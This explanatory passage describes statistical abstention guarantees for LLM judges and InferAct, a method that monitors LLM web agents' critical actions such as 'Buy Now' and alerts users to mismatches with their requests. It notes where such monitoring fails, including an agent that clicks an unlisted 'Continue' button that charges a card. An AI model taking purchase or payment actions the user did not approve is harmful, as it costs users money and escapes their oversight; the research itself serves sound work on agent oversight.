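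Some methods for deciding when to abstain come with a statistical guarantee. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, published one in August 2026 for a judge that has to pick the answer a person would prefer from several. It works in two stages:

1. **Shortlist.** In a sample of $n$ past decisions, the program records the rank the judge gave to the person's choice. It sorts these ranks and takes the one at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. With 199 decisions and $\alpha = 0.1$ this is the 180th. If that rank is 2, the shortlist for a new decision contains the judge's top two answers, and it includes the person's choice with a probability of at least 90%.
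2. **Choice.** The judge picks from the shortlist only if its favorite leads the runner-up by a minimum margin. Otherwise it abstains. The program sets the margin so that, with high confidence, the error rate among accepted cases is at most $\varepsilon$.

If both $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ are 0.1, the judge agrees with the person in at least $0.9 \cdot 0.9 = 81\%$ of the cases in which it makes a choice. To establish an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, the second stage needs 29 labeled, accepted cases with no errors, or more if there are errors.

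With the shortlist, higher confidence still usually means higher agreement when there are many candidates. Li, Zhou and colleagues counted how often a stricter confidence cutoff failed to raise agreement. For a large Qwen2.5 model choosing among summaries, this happened in 14% of comparisons with 5 candidates and 34% with 20. Within each of the two stages, it happened in no more than 8% for any model or dataset in the comparison.

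The guarantee rests on three assumptions. Past and future decisions must be exchangeable, which roughly means they come from the same mix of cases. Each decision must have exactly one answer that people prefer. A larger margin must not make the shortlist more likely to miss that answer. The researchers support this last assumption with data but do not prove it.

Agent tasks can violate the first two assumptions. The steps of one attempt are not exchangeable because they depend on each other, as Lin and colleagues note. A sample with one decision from each task would be closer to exchangeable. There may also be no single best action, such as when two links lead to the same page. The guarantee covers agreement on which candidate is best, not whether that candidate is worth taking. If all five candidates are bad purchases, the method can correctly pick the least bad one. Including "do nothing"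 among the candidates, in the labeled sample as well, would give the method an option to select when none of the others is good enough.

InferAct, an earlier method without a statistical guarantee, checks only the actions that can do the most harm. Fang, Zhu and Gurevych (2024), in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents*, had people list these critical actions in advance, such as "Buy Now" in the simulated shop WebShop. The agent works freely until it attempts one of them. A language model then infers what task the agent's actions would accomplish. In a second call, it checks whether accomplishing that task would fulfill the user's request. For a critical action in the middle of a task, it also judges whether the agent is on the right track. If the answer is no, the program alerts the user before the action takes effect.

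In one case, a user asked for 66-by-66-inch blackout shades, and the agent was about to buy custom-sized ones. Of the detectors compared, only InferAct flagged the mismatch. It had the best balance of caught errors and avoided false alarms in eight of the nine combinations of three environments and three models.

Fang and colleagues also measured how much such alerts help if the user can check at most half of the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo played the user and wrote feedback with access to the correct answers, and the agent could retry up to three times. The agent's success rate on WebShop rose from 30.0% to 47.7% with InferAct, compared with 42.7% with the next best detector and 57.0% when the simulated user checked every task. False alarms counted toward the limit, so a detector that raised too many left fewer checks for real mistakes.

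The version of InferAct that produced these results outputs a probability and alerts the user when it exceeds the threshold that worked best on a development set. That threshold was chosen to balance missed errors against false alarms, not to minimize cost, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the two equally is a simplification. The probabilities were poorly calibrated in WebShop, with calibration errors between 0.19 and 0.39 depending on the model. A designer who wants to apply the cost rule would first have to replace these probabilities with measured success rates.

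InferAct also assumes that the request is clear, that the user can recognize a mistake, and that the list of critical actions is complete. The last assumption is easy to satisfy in WebShop, which has a single "Buy Now" button. On the open web, a button labeled "Continue" may charge the user's card, and an agent that checks only the actions on its list would click it without asking.
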